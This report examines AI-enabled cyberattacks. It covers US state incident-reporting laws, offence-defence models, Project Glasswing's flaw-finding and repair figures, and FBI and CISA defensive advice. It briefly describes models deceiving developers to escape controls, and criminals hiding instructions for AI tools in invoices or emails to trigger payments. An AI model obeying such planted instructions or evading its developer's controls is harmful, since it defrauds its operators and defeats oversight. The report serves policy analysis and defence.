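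The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two count only if they cause death or injury: loss of control over a model, and theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to its weights. A third is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The fourth is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true, and customer misuse fits most naturally in this category.

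That is a very high threshold. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain other crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Customer misuse can therefore be reportable, but a campaign like the one against 1,200 online shops almost certainly isn't. Nor is the espionage that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, since people approved its main steps.

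The condition about human oversight could let a developer avoid reporting an attack because the attacker was more closely involved. Suppose an attacker's agents shut down 30 hospitals and 60 patients die. If the attacker only named the goal, the developer would have to report it. If the attacker approved each hospital in turn, the developer could argue that it didn't have to, although the harm is the same and the attacker is more to blame. The law also requires reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and merely encourages them about others. A cheap model that can break into a clinic may fall below that threshold.

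New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to IRMI, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a near-complete rewrite based on the Californian law (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025), and further changes in March 2026 brought the two laws closer (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, 2026). Ordinary misuse by customers is therefore unlikely to be reportable in New York either.

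Sources differ slightly on when the 72 hours begin. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) says that the period starts when the developer determines that one has occurred. A company might reasonably believe an incident has occurred two weeks before it determines that one has, so this difference could matter more than the gap between the two states' deadlines.

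Late discovery can delay a report more than the legal deadlines do. If a provider takes 21 days to notice an incident, its report is due to New York by day 24 and to California by day 36. Neither deadline can help stop a three-hour attack. Reports this late are for learning what went wrong, and few people will see them. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. The state's incident-reporting law lets officials share reports with the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't set up a way to share them with other AI companies.

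Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to. To use it, a victim would have to know that an AI model was involved and which one, and often only the provider knows both. For the smaller attacks that these laws leave out, requiring providers to warn, within a day, any victim they can identify would be more useful than requiring a report to the state, because the victim could still change its passwords before the attacker returned.

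## Can defenders gain as much from AI as attackers?

A prompt warning gives a victim time to act, but somebody still has to fix the vulnerability the attacker used. AI can help fix vulnerabilities and can find them before anybody exploits them. Whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

### When both sides search harder

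Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance changes with how much both sides invest, although people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. For example, a wall along half a border is almost useless because an army can walk round it. Extending the wall along the whole border may stop the army, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value.

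They apply the same idea to flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Suppose that a program has *N* flaws, that the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, both at random, and that the attacker can use only the ones the defender missed. The attacker can then expect

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

usable flaws. If the program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker gets 90 usable ones. If each side finds 500, the attacker gets 250. But if each finds 900, the number falls back to 90, and if each finds all 1,000, the attacker has nothing. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender.

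Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A fully defended point must withstand attack.
- With enough investment, the defender must be able to defend every point.
- With less investment, the defender must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The attacker must achieve almost nothing if every point holds.

They doubt that missile defence qualifies, because a ship can't fill the whole sky with its own missiles. If both sides fire twice as many missiles, more of the attacker's get through.

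Automated flaw-finding clearly misses some flaws at present, and it is much less certain that defenders can find nearly all of them. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. The older model had presumably missed most of the flaws, and a newer one may reveal that Mythos Preview did too. Even if AI finds nearly all the old flaws, defenders gain a lasting advantage only if they also find new ones faster than programmers introduce them.

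The last condition holds for the model but not for intrusions in general, because an attacker with a stolen password can get into a network whose software has no flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automation could favor either attackers or defenders in the short term. One reason is that AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would leave attackers with fewer that defenders had missed. Some evidence supports this. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in its public ledger of flaws as duplicates by November 2026, although some of these may be flaws that Anthropic itself recorded twice.

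The model counts a flaw as closed once the defender has found it, so it leaves out repair. If the defender fixes only a share *r* of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them, the attacker can expect *A* × (1 − *rD*/*N*) usable flaws. The table compares fixing every flaw found with fixing 12%, roughly the share of Anthropic's reports that open-source developers had acted on by November.

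| Flaws each side finds, out of 1,000 | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99 |
| 500 | 250 | 470 |
| 900 | 90 | 803 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 880 |

If defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker until every flaw has been found. Overlap between the two sides' tools then becomes a danger, because an attacker's model will probably also find the flaws that a defender's model found easily.

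### Where each side has the advantage

An attacker needs only one way in. If a company has 200 internet-facing systems, each with an independent 1% chance of an exploitable weakness, the chance that at least one has one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Failed attempts also do attackers little harm, as the campaign against 1,200 online shops showed. A hospital, however, has to test a patch before installing it, because a faulty one could stop the pharmacy from dispensing medicines.

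Inside the network, the odds partly reverse in the defender's favor, because a single alarm can expose the intruder. An agent that takes 20 actions, each with a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. An alarm helps only if a person or software responds before the intruder has finished.

Defenders can also look for flaws before attackers do, because a company can test a program before releasing it. A flaw found then may take minutes to fix, and no customer is running the program yet. If the company keeps its source code private, it can search the code directly, while outsiders have to work from the finished product. A single fix can also protect everyone who uses the program.

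A fix can take a long time to reach users after a developer has written it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses cases where a project has fixed a flaw in its main code but not in a released version. With open-source software, the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers while users remain unprotected. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that projects therefore have to release fixes faster.

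### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, is the largest public test of using AI to find software flaws. Companies that searched their own code did well. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Companies using a separate Anthropic tool with an ordinary Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

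Progress was much slower in open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

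The first bottleneck is human review. The outside firms had checked only 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report many of those they had confirmed. The next bottleneck is repair. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, had released fixes for 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic writes that some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The 629 fixes protect only users who have installed them.

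Anthropic has sped up reporting by sending 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. This shifts the checking to maintainers, who are already short of time. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Stenberg received 45 reports. Of the 25 judged so far, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. If each of the 25 took two hours to assess, Stenberg's project spent more than eight hours for every minor flaw it confirmed.

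That record looks very different from the 94% of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed. One project isn't enough to show which figure is more typical, and the two measure different things. The firms count a flaw as valid even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. They also focus on the findings that look most serious, and Claude's own judgement of seriousness is unreliable. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

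Garrity of VulnCheck, the project's most persistent critic, counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them from between early September and early November. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers have released. Garrity's own September article puts the wider count at 421, so it rose by about 200 in those two months. But Anthropic added almost 12,000 possible flaws in the same period, so the backlog grew much larger on either count.

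Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. It could equally be a sign of success, since the project exists to fix flaws before attackers use them. Both Anthropic and VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, have a commercial interest in the question. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to check its claims. Anthropic says that publishing them before users have installed the patches would put those users at risk. That is a good reason for a delay, but it means outsiders largely have to take the partners' word for their results.

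Better checking before a report goes out seems to help. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen runs a small flaw-finding service that checks every finding and sends evidence with it. Maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. A service that small can choose projects whose maintainers respond quickly, so it may not do as well with thousands of reports. Still, the gap between 80% and 12% suggests that spending on checking and repair would now do more good than spending on finding more flaws. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

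For now, companies that own their code and pay people to repair it are best placed to benefit from AI. AI finds the same kinds of flaws in volunteer projects, but these projects lack the staff to fix them, even though many companies depend on their software.

### What the FBI and CISA advise

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency dated 30 November, states that attack frameworks let attackers work faster, attack more organisations and try more routes, but don't change the techniques they use or the flaws they target. Familiar precautions therefore still work, but organisations have less time to put them in place. The FBI gave similar advice on 5 December.

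Both agencies want organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet. If the company with 200 exposed systems took 150 of them offline or put them behind a private connection, the chance of at least one opening would fall from 87% to about 39%, even if it patched no faster. The FBI also recommends starting with weaknesses on a path to something valuable instead of working down a list sorted by severity, because AI agents combine several small mistakes to gain control.

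The FBI also wants organisations to replace permanent machine credentials, such as the keys that let one program use another, with tokens that expire quickly and allow only a narrow task. If a token expires after an hour, a thief can't usefully sell it the next day. The short lifetime gives much less protection against an AI agent that uses the token within seconds of stealing it, so the narrow permissions matter at least as much as the expiry time. An intruder who controls the machine that receives the tokens may also be able to wait for the next one.

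CISA adds that organisations should divide their networks so that one compromised machine doesn't expose the rest, adopt sign-in methods that resist phishing, and keep their logs where an intruder can't alter them. It also tells them to patch promptly, starting with the riskiest flaws. Prompt patching will become harder as AI uncovers more flaws. According to The Record, Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which they will have to install many updates in quick succession.

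### Automatic containment and its mistakes

The FBI recommends using software to contain attacks automatically, by cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, and having staff review the incident afterwards. CISA more cautiously asks organisations to name people who may carry out containment steps that the organisation has approved and tested in advance, and it doesn't mention automatic action. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists as one policy option requiring a human to authorise any consequential security action initiated by AI.

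A named employee may be too slow to contain an attack, since criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine. But automatic containment also cuts off innocent users and working systems, and neither the FBI nor CISA estimates what those mistakes cost.

A simple rule shows when it is worth the risk. Let *C* be the cost of isolating a machine by mistake and *B* the benefit of isolating a compromised one immediately instead of waiting for a person. Automatic isolation pays when the probability of a real attack is above

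*C* / (*C* + *B*).

Suppose that isolating a computer immediately during a real attack saves a hospital $100,000. If wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $200 in lost work, the software should act when the chance of an attack is above 0.2%. If wrongly isolating the system that dispenses medicines costs $50,000, the software should act only when the chance is above 33%. But a patient who misses a dose may suffer harm that money can't make up for, so the hospital might reasonably require a person's approval before isolating that system, whatever the probability.

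Cheap mistakes add up too. If the hospital has 5,000 laptops and the software wrongly isolates one in a thousand each day, it makes about 1,800 mistakes a year, costing $365,000. It would have to stop four $100,000 attacks a year to justify that cost. An attacker who learns what triggers the software could also set it off deliberately to make the hospital shut down its own services. The FBI warns organisations to check an internet address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses, and one that an attacker used last month may now belong to a legitimate business.

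The three agencies' positions are easier to reconcile if automatic actions are limited and easy to undo. Software can suspend an account for an hour, and an employee then restores or cancels it. Deleting the account or shutting down a hospital ward's systems can wait for a person to decide. GAO's option concerns actions that AI initiates, so it need not rule out a fixed rule that suspends any account behaving in a specified way. GAO also suggests keeping a rule-based or manual fallback in case a defensive AI system fails.

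### Defences that don't depend on the model

Some measures work just as well against an attacker using an open-weight model, a stolen account or no AI at all. One is to sell products that are secure by default. GAO describes an attack reported in February 2026 in which a person with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices with stolen credentials. The devices had weak passwords and didn't ask for a second proof of identity. If the manufacturer had required one by default, the stolen passwords alone would not have been enough. Secure defaults suit a dental clinic particularly well because nobody there has to know about the threat or change any settings. However, they make products less convenient to use, and some older equipment may stop working with the new settings.

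A bank can stop fraud before the payment goes through. At one Glasswing partner bank, criminals took over a customer's email account, made fake phone calls and requested a $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop it. Delaying large first payments to a new recipient by a day would give customers, and banks without such a model, some time to notice the same fraud. It would also hold up honest payments, including urgent ones, so it makes sense only for transfers large enough to justify the wait. Criminals can also hide instructions to a company's AI tool in an invoice or email, so the FBI recommends that tools that read outside material should not be able to make payments without human approval.

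In biology, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. But a customer whom one company rejects can try another, so screening by most companies protects people much less than screening by all of them. This is a strong argument for making screening a legal requirement.

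Making fake sexual images on a private computer involves no such checkpoint.

### Adaptation or restriction?

One argument for spending on defences instead of restricting models is that open-weight models soon catch up with the restricted ones. Fixing a flaw in a program gives lasting protection against attacks on that flaw, including those by humans, and doesn't require a company to decide which customers to trust. Restrictions also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it analyse an attack.

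Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, supports this optimism with historical evidence. New technologies have repeatedly helped both attackers and defenders, and death rates in conflict show no clear long-run trend. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Countries might fight less even as attack becomes easier, for example because they fear retaliation. The death rate also leaves out what people spend on staying safe. Companies that have to triple their security budgets to keep losses from intrusion steady are worse off.

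A more serious objection is that defenders need time to adapt, and with some harms they don't have it. If a new kind of fraud costs $1 million a day and banks take 100 days to stop it, the loss is a painful but limited $100 million. An infection that doubles every five days would grow from one case to about a million in the same period. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later research, but their conditions suggest that disease is a bad case for defenders. A vaccine may not exist until after the outbreak, so defenders can't protect every point in advance, and the vaccine then has to reach people one at a time.

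Computer intrusion is somewhere between these cases. Most victims can recover, and the attacks of 2026 mainly exploited weaknesses that system owners already knew how to fix, so adaptation deserves most of the money. The Glasswing figures are a reason to spend it on repair. But an attack that shut down many hospitals or a power grid at once could kill people before anyone had adapted. For such attacks, and even more for biology, it is reasonable to restrict the most dangerous abilities and accept that some legitimate users will lose access. A six-month delay could give a government time to require every DNA supplier to screen its orders.
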